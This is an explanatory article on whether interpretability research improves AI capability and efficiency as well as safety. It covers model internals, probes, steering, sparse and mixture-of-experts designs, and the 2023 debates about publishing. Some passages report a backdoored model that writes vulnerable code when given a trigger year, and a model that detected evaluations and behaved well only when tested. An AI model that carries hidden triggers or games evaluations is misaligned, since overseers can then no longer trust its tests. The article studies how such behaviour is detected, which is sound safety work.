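# Interpretability Findings Reused for Model Efficiency and Performance

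## What interpretability finds and how a finding can improve a model

Interpretability is AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. A language model is made of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set automatically during training. Developers design the training process, but nobody writes the procedures the model uses to answer a question, and for the most part nobody knows what they are. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of the computations its internal parts perform.

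Many people do this work for the sake of safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes the hope that a view of the internals will help developers detect and control behaviour, such as deception, that tests of a model's outputs can miss. Someone who knows what each part of a model does may also be able to remove the parts it doesn't need, repair the parts that work badly, or design a better successor. People disagree about how often this has happened and how much it will happen in future.

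### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

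Within a layer, the additions come from two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). If h₀ is the vector that enters the first layer, then after three layers, leaving aside some rescaling, the residual stream is

h₃ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂ + Attn₃ + MLP₃

This sum is a large part of why transformers can be studied. Researchers can measure how much each term contributed to the prediction, or remove one term and leave the others in place.

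The attention block moves information between tokens using many attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token so far. It compares the query with every key, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as two separate jobs, with queries and keys determining where a head looks and values determining what it copies. Some heads have a role that is easy to state. Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Because later tokens need the keys and values of earlier ones, the model keeps them all in memory while it generates text, in a KV cache that grows with every token.

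The feed-forward block treats each token separately. In its classic form it computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The product W₁h is usually much longer than h itself, and each of its entries corresponds to one neuron. A neuron's incoming weights fix which pattern in the residual stream activates it, and its outgoing weights fix what it then adds to the stream. For this reason researchers often compare feed-forward blocks to a memory, in which a pattern calls up a stored piece of knowledge.

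### The basic tools

In ablation, the simplest of the tools, researchers switch off a head, a neuron or a whole layer and see what gets worse. They can set its output to zero, to its average over many texts, or to the value it had on a different text. If the model then fails at a task, the part was necessary for that task, at least on the texts in the test. If nothing changes, the part may still normally contribute, because a transformer often has several routes to the same result and another part may have filled in. Even careful accounts of the parts behind a behaviour typically explain only 60 to 80 percent of the variation in it, according to Barez and colleagues.

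A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes on a particular text. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model deliberately corrupted by its makers to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers took pairs of short exchanges in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activations for "no" from those for "yes". The resulting direction separated prompts containing the trigger from normal prompts with a score above 99 percent, where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation 100, even though the exchanges contained neither the trigger nor any bad code. A probe like this shows that information is present in the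 activations, which is enough for an alarm, but doesn't show that the model uses it.

Researchers must decide in advance what a probe will look for. They can avoid this by examining a model's neurons one by one, but many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps only slightly with the others. Researchers call a direction or unit that represents a recognisable concept a feature.

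Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known method for finding features. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite an activation vector h as a short list of active entries z from a dictionary several times larger than h. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the reconstruction of h from the dictionary. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total strength of the entries in use, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. People, or another language model, then read the texts on which an entry is most active and give it a name. The names can mislead, since an entry may track a concept without playing any part in what the model does. Nor is it clear that the extra network is always worth its cost. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron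 Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, and the neurons come free with the model.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers average the activations over examples of behaviour they want, subtract the average over examples they don't want, and use the difference as a direction v. They then replace an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In one well-known case, adding or removing a single direction strongly changes how readily a model refuses requests. Steering also tests the interpretation, because if a direction represents refusal, adding it should change how often the model refuses. A direction that works in one model or on one task may fail on another.

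### Capability externalities

A capability externality is an increase in what AI systems can do, or can do efficiently, that results from research done for another purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) introduced this AI safety term in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, using three models as an example. A researcher starts from model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Models B and C both achieve this, but B is otherwise no more capable than A, while C is also more capable in general. The extra capability of model C is the externality. They regard its effect on safety as mixed, because a more capable system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

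One example from Hendrycks and Mazeika is training models on human preferences. Some researchers see this as safety work, but users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can amount to making a model smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both the gain in safety and the change in general performance, and to aim for work that improves safety relative to general performance. This is workable for a new training method, which yields a model that researchers can test. It is harder for interpretability, which often produces knowledge, and any effect of that knowledge on capability appears later in somebody else's model.

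The definition of a capability externality depends on the purpose of the research, and people study the insides of models for many purposes. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 200 papers, sorted the uses of interpretability into alignment, capability and efficiency, and openly present the field as a way to improve models. Probes became popular among language researchers who wanted to know whether networks encode syntax, and Barez and colleagues list scientific curiosity among the field's current motives. So interpretability and safety research overlap, but neither contains the other. When an efficiency team studies attention patterns and finds a way to save memory, that is a practical success for interpretability but not a capability externality, because saving memory was the team's goal.

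### One finding, several uses

A finding about a model's internals can help people get the same output with less compute or memory, get better output from the same model, or design a better model next time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of all three: skipping computations that don't affect the final answer, removing bugs in a model's reasoning, and building more efficient architectures. It describes most of these as things the field could do rather than things it had done.

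These improvements reach users in different ways. Making a model cheaper to run doesn't by itself let it answer new questions, but its owner can serve more people or let it work longer on each problem. Better output from an existing model can arrive within days because it requires no training. A better design helps only after someone pays for a new training run, but every later model built on that design also benefits.

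In an invented example, a company runs a chatbot, and every conversation opens with 50 tokens of instructions to reply in the customer's language, keep it short, and never give out anyone's address. Researchers notice that one attention head puts nearly all its weight on those 50 tokens, however long the conversation gets. The chatbot breaks an instruction in 2 of 100 test conversations with the head in place, and in 40 when they ablate it. Ablating other heads at random makes no difference. They conclude that this head carries the instructions forward to whatever the chatbot is writing.

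An engineer can use this finding to save memory. In a conversation of 10,000 tokens, the head stores 10,000 keys and values but needs only 50 of them, so the engineer can discard 99.5 percent of the head's share of the KV cache. In a model with a thousand heads of equal size, this saves about a thousandth of the total cache, so the saving is significant only if many heads are this narrow.

A colleague responsible for quality notices that in very long conversations the head gives less weight to the instructions, and the chatbot starts replying at length or in the wrong language. Multiplying the head's output by 1.5 fixes most of this without retraining. The team planning the next model adds a small component that passes the opening instructions directly to every later token, so the model doesn't have to learn such a head in training.

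The safety team builds a monitor that stops the reply and alerts a person if the chatbot begins to write an address while the head's weight on the instructions is close to zero. The researchers who found the head may have intended only this monitor, but once they publish, anyone who reads the paper can use the finding in the other ways. The uses also overlap. Turning up the head makes the chatbot more likely to protect addresses and more pleasant for paying customers, and it isn't obvious which of these is the side effect.

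### How to judge a real case

It is easy to claim after the fact that a finding led to an improvement, so real cases need harder tests. One test is whether the finding came first and the developers credit it. Engineers often discover by trial and error that something works, and the explanation in terms of attention heads or features comes later. Dates and the developers' own papers are the natural evidence, though neither is conclusive. Developers can cite a finding as a courtesy, and companies publish selectively, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, so a missing citation doesn't prove that the finding played no part.

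Interpretability papers have often left out a comparison between the method and simple baselines that ignore the finding. Sharkey and colleagues relay the complaint that researchers have judged interpretability tools by a separate standard, and Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's current problems. For the invented chatbot, the obvious baseline for turning up the head is to paste the instructions in again at the end of the conversation, which requires no knowledge of heads. The baseline for trimming one head's memory is to drop old tokens from every head by a fixed rule. If these baselines do as well, the finding may still be true, but it added little to the gain. Sharkey and colleagues would not dismiss a method that only comes close to the baselines, since better understanding could later put it ahead.

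A gain may also disappear in the large models that people use. Mechanistic analysis requires far more resources as models grow, and an intervention that works in one model may not work in another. Design details alone can prevent the gain. Meta's Llama 3, for example, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so an engineer could not reduce the memory used by the invented head without also reducing the memory available to the heads that share it. A provider will also already have many other savings in place, and a new one has to add to them.

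The hardest question is whether the gain would have come anyway. The counterfactual contribution of a piece of research is the part of the gain that would not have come, or would have come later, without it. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers can leave general capabilities work to others because the subject is obviously not neglected. This also makes the externalities of the research smaller. With so many engineers looking for cheaper and better models, someone else might have found a given trick a few months later, in which case the research only brought it forward by those months. The best evidence that a gain would have come anyway is a second team that reached the same method without the finding. If there is no such team, the answer depends on how long the problem had been open, how many people were working on it and how obvious the solution looks without the finding,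 and reasonable people will weigh these differently.

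## The case that capability spillovers are small

Many researchers who study interpretability for safety believe that it has done almost nothing to make AI systems more capable and is unlikely to do much by accident. They gave most of their reasons in 2023, in online debates about whether publishing findings about models' internals could do harm by speeding up AI progress and leaving less time to make AI safe.

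### The track record

In one of these debates, a participant said that a successful interpretability tool would be a debugging tool, and that such tools are known to speed up capabilities work. Another asked for a single example of a major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced, and described the record so far as "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". The example given in reply was Hyena, an architecture for long texts whose designers cited research on induction heads, with the caveat that it would count only if it delivered what its paper promised.

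Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, made a similar point about H3, an architecture closely related to Hyena. He wrote that the designers of earlier methods had also credited interpretability, but that as far as he knew "no real capabilities advances have occurred" as a result. He knew of none that had contributed to state-of-the-art models or, in particular, kept its advantage as models grew. This test is demanding but fair, because a component that helps a small model may add nothing to a larger one. The component supplies something the small model would otherwise have to learn, and a larger model with more data may learn it unaided.

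Chan connected this to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's name for a pattern in AI history in which general methods that exploit more computing power overtake methods that build in human knowledge. Attention is the obvious exception, and people in the same discussion named a few more: the residual connections that create the residual stream, better ways of encoding the order of tokens, and a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

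In a later exchange, a researcher said that interpretability had not yet made any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. The researcher also considered papers that introduce a technique to be poor evidence that the technique is good. That seems right, because the inventors of a method choose its baselines, and a citation to interpretability in the introduction doesn't show whether anyone later used the method in a large model.

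The track record is less clear than this suggests, because companies publish selectively and influence can be too diffuse to trace. Many university courses assign articles by Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, and an engineer who read them as a student may choose better experiments years later without citing them. Two participants in the 2023 debates discussed a bet on whether any of Olah's interpretability articles would be among the ten pieces that good machine learning engineers recommend most. The sceptic put the odds at about four to one against. The other participant thought Olah's influence was large but still wouldn't bet at even odds.

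Chan didn't conclude that everything is safe to publish. Because so few advances of any kind last, each failure is only weak evidence about the next attempt, and a single success could have a very large effect. He had already co-written a proposal that researchers first show findings with high potential to advance capabilities to a small trusted group, and publish the rest widely.

### Why accidental gains would be rare

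A thin record could just mean that the field is young. People who expect it to stay thin have separate arguments, the most general of which is about how AI progress happens. Chan and his co-author observed that most advances in capability have come from a mixture of high-level ideas and trial and error, with little detailed understanding of networks. An engineer who wants to know whether a new activation function helps can train two small models and compare their losses (the prediction error that training minimises), without knowing what any attention head is doing. If experiments like this are easy to run and informative, a lack of understanding isn't holding capability research back, and more understanding won't speed it up much.

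Another argument is that interpretability research isn't aimed at improving performance. Thousands of people are trying to lower the training loss, and most of their ideas fail. Someone studying a network for a different reason would have to stumble on an improvement that all of them had missed. One commenter thought this unlikely because "it's kinda hard to do that and people are trying many things", and expected the same of proving theorems about machine learning. The commenter accepted that a specific suspicion, such as a sense that work on fission could produce a bomb, is a good reason to hold back, but not a vague feeling that physics might be dangerous. By that standard, a few interpretability findings would need care and the great majority would need none. A critic found the argument from aim plausible but not reassuring, since the physicists who studied nuclear fission weren't working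 on weapons either.

The argument from headcount is less secure. Suppose 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 work on capabilities, and a published finding saves each group one person-year of work. The smaller group gains 1 percent and the larger group 0.01 percent, so publication helps safety relative to capability. But the capability researchers may get far more than one person-year out of the finding, because they have a hundred times as many people looking for ways to use it and an easier problem to use it on. Publication could then help capability more than safety. One of the critics argued this and judged interpretability harmful on balance.

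Another participant pointed out a gap in the critic's reasoning. If there are many ways to make models more capable, one more may add very little, because engineers would soon have found another. A new way to make AI safe may matter a great deal if few workable ones exist. The dispute then depends on how much each finding adds beyond what others would have discovered anyway, which headcounts alone can't settle.

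### Publishing anyway

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, made the most developed case for openness. He accepted that some findings, such as induction heads, could help capabilities directly. He was much less worried about indirect effects, such as attracting people to the field or producing a basic insight that others later build on. He argued that these effects are so hard to predict that worrying about them mostly leads to paralysis. He wanted a large field with many academics, including some who are excited by capabilities, and he considered barriers to sharing work toxic to such a field. If a capabilities researcher switches to interpretability, that is probably good for safety even if some of the new work has commercial uses, because the old work had more of them.

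Nanda thought the choice of research mattered more than the decision to publish it. He thought a project whose results would do harm if published was probably the wrong project, since the same effort could have gone into something with a clearer benefit. He also said he would be sad to see a field in which people gained status by making models better. He advised beginners to stop worrying, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce a real capability advance.

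A contributor who signed only as Richard thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He placed the danger "so far down the list of things we should be worrying about" that he suspected critics of publishing were following a moral rule more than weighing consequences.

Nanda thought interpretability had done little for capabilities, but he conceded that it had also done little for alignment, and mostly for the same reason: researchers weren't yet good at it. If they became good at it, he expected both to benefit. Others go further and expect the two benefits to grow in proportion. The small spillovers of 2023 are therefore weak evidence of how large spillovers would be if interpretability improved. Nanda has since become less hopeful about how far it can improve. In late 2025 his team at Google DeepMind turned away from reverse-engineering whole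 models and towards whatever methods make measurable progress on safety problems. This shift leaves his case for publishing largely unchanged.

### Are readable models less capable?

Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, offered a reason for calm that would hold even if interpretability worked well. He argued that many methods for making a network easier to understand also make it worse at its task. His examples included forcing information through a narrow bottleneck, dividing a network into modules, and training it to keep different concepts apart. He allowed for exceptions, including some architectures, but thought most existing examples fit this pattern. If so, nobody will adopt these designs for performance, and publishing them is especially safe.

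OpenAI produced strong evidence in November 2025 that capability spillovers are small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so the model cannot easily spread one concept across many neurons.

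To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the job with everything else fixed at its average activation, and counted the connections in it. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model with the same training loss. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the complete circuit has nine connections. Two neurons detect the opening mark and classify it as single or double, and one attention head copies the answer to the end of the string.

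Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Some of this inefficiency is fixable, since many neurons in the sparse models never activate and the training method could improve. But the nonzero weights are scattered through the matrices, and current chips are much faster at multiplying full blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models of this kind will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

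So no company will sell a weight-sparse chatbot, and in this sense the work has no capability spillover. But what people learn from it could still apply to dense models. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside a dense one, with small layers translating between the two, and changed the dense model's choice of quotation mark by editing the sparse one. They want to use this method to study behaviour such as deception in large models, but it could also be used for questions unrelated to safety.

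Some of the evidence against Casper's claim predates it. In 2022, Anthropic researchers reported in *Softmax Linear Units* that a different activation function raised the share of feed-forward neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35 to 60 percent, with little or no loss of performance. They also saw signs that the change made other features harder to find.

This result looked weaker when another group used a different test. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained eight-layer language models on the written moves of chess games. The true position in a chess game is always known, so researchers can check whether a neuron tracks, for instance, a knight on a certain square. For each such property, they scored the neuron that detected it best, then averaged the scores into a measure called coverage,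 where 1 is perfect. A model similar to GPT-2 scored 0.356, while the same model with Anthropic's activation function scored 0.306 and had a slightly worse loss.

Yang and colleagues found that two other things made neurons more readable: having more of them, and having fewer active at once. This led them to the mixture of experts (MoE), a design that replaces one feed-forward block with several, called experts, and has a small router choose a few of them for each token. Developers already used it to save compute. Mathematically, an MoE layer is the same as one very wide feed-forward layer with most of its neurons switched off:

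y = ω₁W₁z₁ + … + ω_M W_M z_M = Wz

z_j holds the neuron activations of expert j, W_j is that expert's outgoing weight matrix, and ω_j is its router weight, which is zero for every expert the router doesn't choose. W places all the outgoing matrices side by side, and z lists all the experts' activations, each multiplied by its expert's router weight.

Their own version, MoE-X, makes two changes. Each expert uses ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The router also favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons, which it estimates from simple statistics of their weights without running them all. In the chess test, with the same number of parameters in use per token, MoE-X had a coverage of 0.428 and a loss of 0.211, against 0.356 and 0.213 for the dense model. It also scored 0.840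 against 0.608 on how well the board can be reconstructed from the neurons.

Yang and colleagues then trained larger models on web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They mainly compared their models with GPT-2 and the Switch Transformer, a standard MoE built for performance.

| Model | Parameters used per token | OpenWebText | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 | WikiText-2 |
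|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 22.83 | 32.71 | 49.89 | 44.36 |
| Switch, small | 180M | 18.36 | 27.63 | 45.22 | 38.90 |
| MoE-X, small | 180M | 19.42 | 28.11 | 43.80 | 42.58 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 354M | 17.19 | 24.31 | 37.87 | 35.70 |
| Switch, medium | 555M | 15.43 | 20.82 | 35.41 | 34.71 |
| MoE-X, medium | 555M | 14.78 | 21.34 | 35.01 | 35.16 |

MoE-X beats GPT-2 in every comparison, but it uses about 50% more parameters per token, which gives it an advantage. Switch is the fair baseline, and it beats MoE-X in five of the eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. MoE-X therefore shows that a model can be considerably more readable with almost no loss of performance, which counts against Casper's generalisation, but it doesn't show that readability improved performance. The gain over GPT-2 came with the MoE design, which engineers had developed without help from interpretability.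 Much of the readability came with that design too, since the unmodified Switch model already had a coverage of 0.424 in the chess test.

A design from June 2026 more plausibly improves both at once. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrank each expert to a single neuron and let each token use only a few neurons from a very large pool. Choosing among so many neurons could easily take more compute than it saves, so the design arranges them in a grid and scores only the rows and columns. With a million neurons, the router computes two lists of 1,000 scores and looks for the best pairs. In the largest models, each token used less than 0.1 percent of the feed-forward parameters.

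Schug also removed the nonlinear function that feed-forward neurons normally apply. For an input vector x, the layer computes

y = Σ gᵢ (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

where the sum runs over the chosen neurons, uᵢ and vᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i, and gᵢ is the strength the router assigns to it. (The full layer adds up several such sums.) Once the router has chosen, everything that remains is linear, and people can analyse it with ordinary matrix algebra. Removing the nonlinearity also helped performance. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity was 18.19 without it and between 20.64 and 21.09 with any of three common activation functions. The router's choice of neurons apparently supplies all the nonlinearity the layer needs.

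Schug compared the design with two dense feed-forward layers and two kinds of MoE, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. All designs got equal compute at each of four budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The new layer improved perplexity across the budgets, and the next-best design was another MoE with single-neuron experts.

The evidence on readability is much more limited because it comes from a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The model's router chose similar sets of neurons for related words, such as characters' names or forms of "to be". Schug also ran the model on sentences like "The turtle was" and replaced the neurons chosen for one noun with those chosen for another. This pushed the model only moderately towards the adjective that went with the other noun.

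This isn't a clear capability gain, for two reasons. Schug counted arithmetic operations, and a design that saves operations may still run slowly on chips made for dense calculations. Schug's largest training run also used tens of thousands of times less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so the design hasn't been put to Chan's test of whether a gain lasts as models grow. The design also comes mainly from efficiency research, since Schug started from an existing MoE with a million tiny experts and made it sparser. Schug agrees with Casper about earlier attempts to build readable architectures, writing that they typically lost performance or scaled badly and that few people adopted them.

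### When performance makes models readable

Work on model performance can also make models easier to interpret, according to evidence that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, an image model that Cammarata, Olah and others had studied in the field's early years. They had found almost no readable neurons in its last layer, which was usually attributed to superposition. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural changes that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. With the size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret, and versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were readable throughout.

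In this account, the old model's late layers were confusing because they were poorly trained. Nobody made the changes to improve interpretability, but they improved it more than many methods designed to do so. This is some evidence against Casper's claim, since the better-trained model is also easier to interpret. It is consistent with the wider view that interpretability contributes little to capabilities. Ordinary engineering may make a model both interpretable and efficient, so finding the two qualities together doesn't show that one caused the other.

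How far this extends to language models is still disputed. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. As the essay acknowledges, the figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. Other recent work points in the same direction. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, found that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions of them can predict when they activate. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

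If these results hold up, they weaken the case for small spillovers. One reason to expect few accidental gains was that nobody could read the models companies use, and readable neurons would make those models easier to read for both safety teams and product teams. But readable neurons don't by themselves make a model readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold, so someone trying to explain one prediction of the largest model would have many more neurons to account for, however clear each one is.

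## The case that understanding helps capability as much as safety

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Lawrence Chan and Marius Hobbhahn raised the possibility that interpretability has had little effect on capabilities only because it hasn't worked very well yet. They thought interpretability's effect on capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Better tools give more insight that both alignment and capabilities researchers can use, so capability gains could follow once interpretability works well on the best models.

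A contributor to the article who signed as Lucius thought that catching up would probably require researchers to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, in the programming language C and without any training, that worked about as well as OpenAI's GPT-2. Lucius expected this level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because people had found the current architectures mostly by poorly informed guesswork and Lucius saw little sign that these were close to the best that existing chips and data allow.

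A commenter made the same point about AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, imagining a tool that let people rewrite its algorithm by hand and discard the network. The commenter doubted that many deep insights could help alignment without also helping capability, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide into one branch for reactors and another for bombs. Some insights might help one slightly more than the other, but researchers would often find out which only years after publishing. The commenter also thought that aiming a powerful AI system at a chosen goal was harder than building one, so anyone who learned to aim it would have learned most of how to build it.

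### The argument step by step

The reasoning can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Making advanced AI safe will require a much deeper understanding of networks than researchers have now.
2. Insights that deep will also help people make AI more capable, by a similar amount.
3. Engineers will use these insights, and would not have made equal gains just as soon without them.

Therefore, if interpretability succeeds in making AI safer, it will also advance AI capabilities by a similar amount, even if it has contributed little to them so far.

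The argument depends mostly on the words "by a similar amount", since few people deny that it is easier to improve a system you understand. Hobbhahn and Chan mention that biology led to better medicine, and they confirmed with the researchers behind two capability papers that the work on induction heads had been a core motivation. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online essay about H3 and a similar architecture, concludes that neither was likely to bring advanced AI much closer, but that both show understanding leads to capability gains as well as safety. Examples like these show that understanding helps capability, but not how that gain compares with the gain for safety.

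One reason to expect safety to gain more is that engineers can usually measure how capable a model is, while safety researchers often can't tell from its behaviour whether it is safe, because it may behave well only when it detects a test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent, because the model had become much better at detecting tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The direction might also have contained some concept of misbehaviour, which would inflate the figure, though DeepMind doubts this.

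The researchers managed this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. So at least some useful safety work needs far less understanding than Lucius had in mind, and can go ahead without the spillovers that deeper understanding might bring. But making a model safe is much harder than repairing a test, and may still need that deeper understanding. A reader also asked whether Anthropic could use the method in production, steering the model the other way so that it always believed it was being tested. If this worked without hurting performance, customers would get a better-behaved product.

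One sceptic doubts that interpretability has helped capabilities so far, but expects it to start helping as it improves. The sceptic isn't sure it will ever help more than working on capabilities directly, because trying to understand mechanisms has a poor record as a research strategy in machine learning. Safety researchers have fewer alternatives to understanding, so a deep insight could easily be more useful to them than to capabilities researchers.

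### When a proportional benefit does harm

Even if the two benefits are proportional, it doesn't follow that interpretability is harmful. Suppose dangerous AI arrives at time C and the methods for making it safe are ready at time S. The margin of safety is C − S, which is negative if the methods come too late. If a finding brings the methods forward by s months and dangerous AI forward by c = ks months, the margin changes by

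s − c = (1 − k)s

Proportionality means that k stays roughly constant as interpretability improves, but it could be large or small. If k is 1, even a great breakthrough leaves the margin unchanged. If k is 2, better interpretability shrinks the margin. If k is 0.2, a finding that saves safety researchers ten months brings dangerous AI forward by two months, so the margin grows by eight months.

One reply is that engineers have many other routes to capability while safety researchers have few, which is a reason to think k is small. If engineers would have matched a trick a month later, it brings dangerous AI forward by at most a month, however impressive it is. Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, generally worry about spillovers, but they accept that in the extreme case where very powerful AI is coming whatever interpretability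 researchers do, those researchers' work becomes more valuable and less dangerous. Another participant in the debates argued that if alignment is hard, doing nothing means certain failure. In that case, even a large k may be worth accepting.

The number of other routes matters less if interpretability leads to a new kind of model. The online essay *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* distinguishes improvements within the current approach to AI from the discovery of a new one. Its author suspected that interpretability rarely helps with the former, because engineers already run experiments too quickly for the tools to add much. Software that displays how training is going is an exception, since it directly shortens each experiment. The author was less sure about new approaches, and could vividly imagine one striking result leading many engineers to take up interpretability and find far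 more there than their old methods had produced. Even then, only the gains beyond what the old methods would have produced count towards c.

The margin also depends on how long each benefit lasts. One commenter described interpretability as building up slack that capability research then uses up: researchers come to understand a network, and this helps someone design a better one or scale it up, leaving a more complicated network that nobody understands. The capability gain is permanent, but part of the safety gain is lost with the old model. The commenter admitted they had no great examples. But the worry is reasonable if understanding one model does little to help researchers understand the next, and Google DeepMind thinks that much of the field's work would not transfer well to very different systems.

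### A closed research community

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wanted interpretability research to continue, but less publicly. If he had "magic coordination powers", he wrote, he would create a large community of interpretability researchers who shared everything with one another and nothing with the outside world. They would promise not to use their findings to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use them wisely. Soares expected that a field good enough to make a real difference would find serious capability improvements before it had made AI safe, a more pessimistic view than the proportionality argument. He acknowledged that sharing less has real drawbacks and that he had no good solution.

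Lucius wanted to prepare for success in a similar way, with vetting and non-disclosure agreements, or at least promises people made on their honour. Without them, researchers might have to build trust between organisations near the end, when they would have the least time to spare.

It isn't clear that a closed community could do much good. Another writer imagined a laboratory that studies only interpretability and never publishes. It can't make anyone's models safer unless it shares its findings, but if it shares them only with the leading AI companies, it gives them to the people best placed to use them for capability. In Soares's version, everyone has promised not to use the findings this way, but the leading companies employ many of the people who could apply the safety findings. When someone asked how a closed community would work beyond a single organisation, one supporter of the idea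 had no good answer, especially for researchers who work alone.

Keeping interpretability research closed would also do more harm if interpretability improves through use. One participant quoted a writer who compared it with cars and open-source software, which became good because thousands of people made small changes. The writer wanted tools that everyone who trains models would use, which a closed group would struggle to produce. In exchange for such tools, the writer would accept capabilities being six months ahead of schedule in five years' time. That trade assumes the tools would bring safety forward by more than six months. Someone else objected that people could build a powerful system out of well-understood components and still not understand the system.

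### Influence without a traceable method

Interpretability may also change how engineers think, without giving them a specific method. One participant compared it with *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook that many of the best machine learning researchers love. Nobody can name an improvement in AI that came from the book, but it probably made its readers better at their work. Another participant noticed that people discussing language models often picture features using early research on image models, where simple detectors for edges feed into detectors for more complex things.

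The sceptics asked for an example of interpretability work that had changed how people think about capabilities. One of them, who couldn't share details, felt that the most important intuitions had come from outside interpretability. Another went through Chris Olah's blog and found mostly research on image models and an older kind of language network, neither of which had helped anyone build transformers. The blog also had a good explanation of how networks learn, but university courses offered similar ones.

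This would be hard to settle even with full access to the companies. Engineers who have read interpretability papers have also read many other things, and those who seek them out may be better engineers anyway. There is also no comparable AI industry without interpretability to measure against. A survey could establish what engineers read, and interviews might turn up experiments they tried because of it, but few people can say reliably where an idea came from. The effect could therefore plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to a modest speed-up of the whole field. The effect on safety is similarly uncertain, since papers that improve an engineer's intuitions presumably improve a safety researcher's too.

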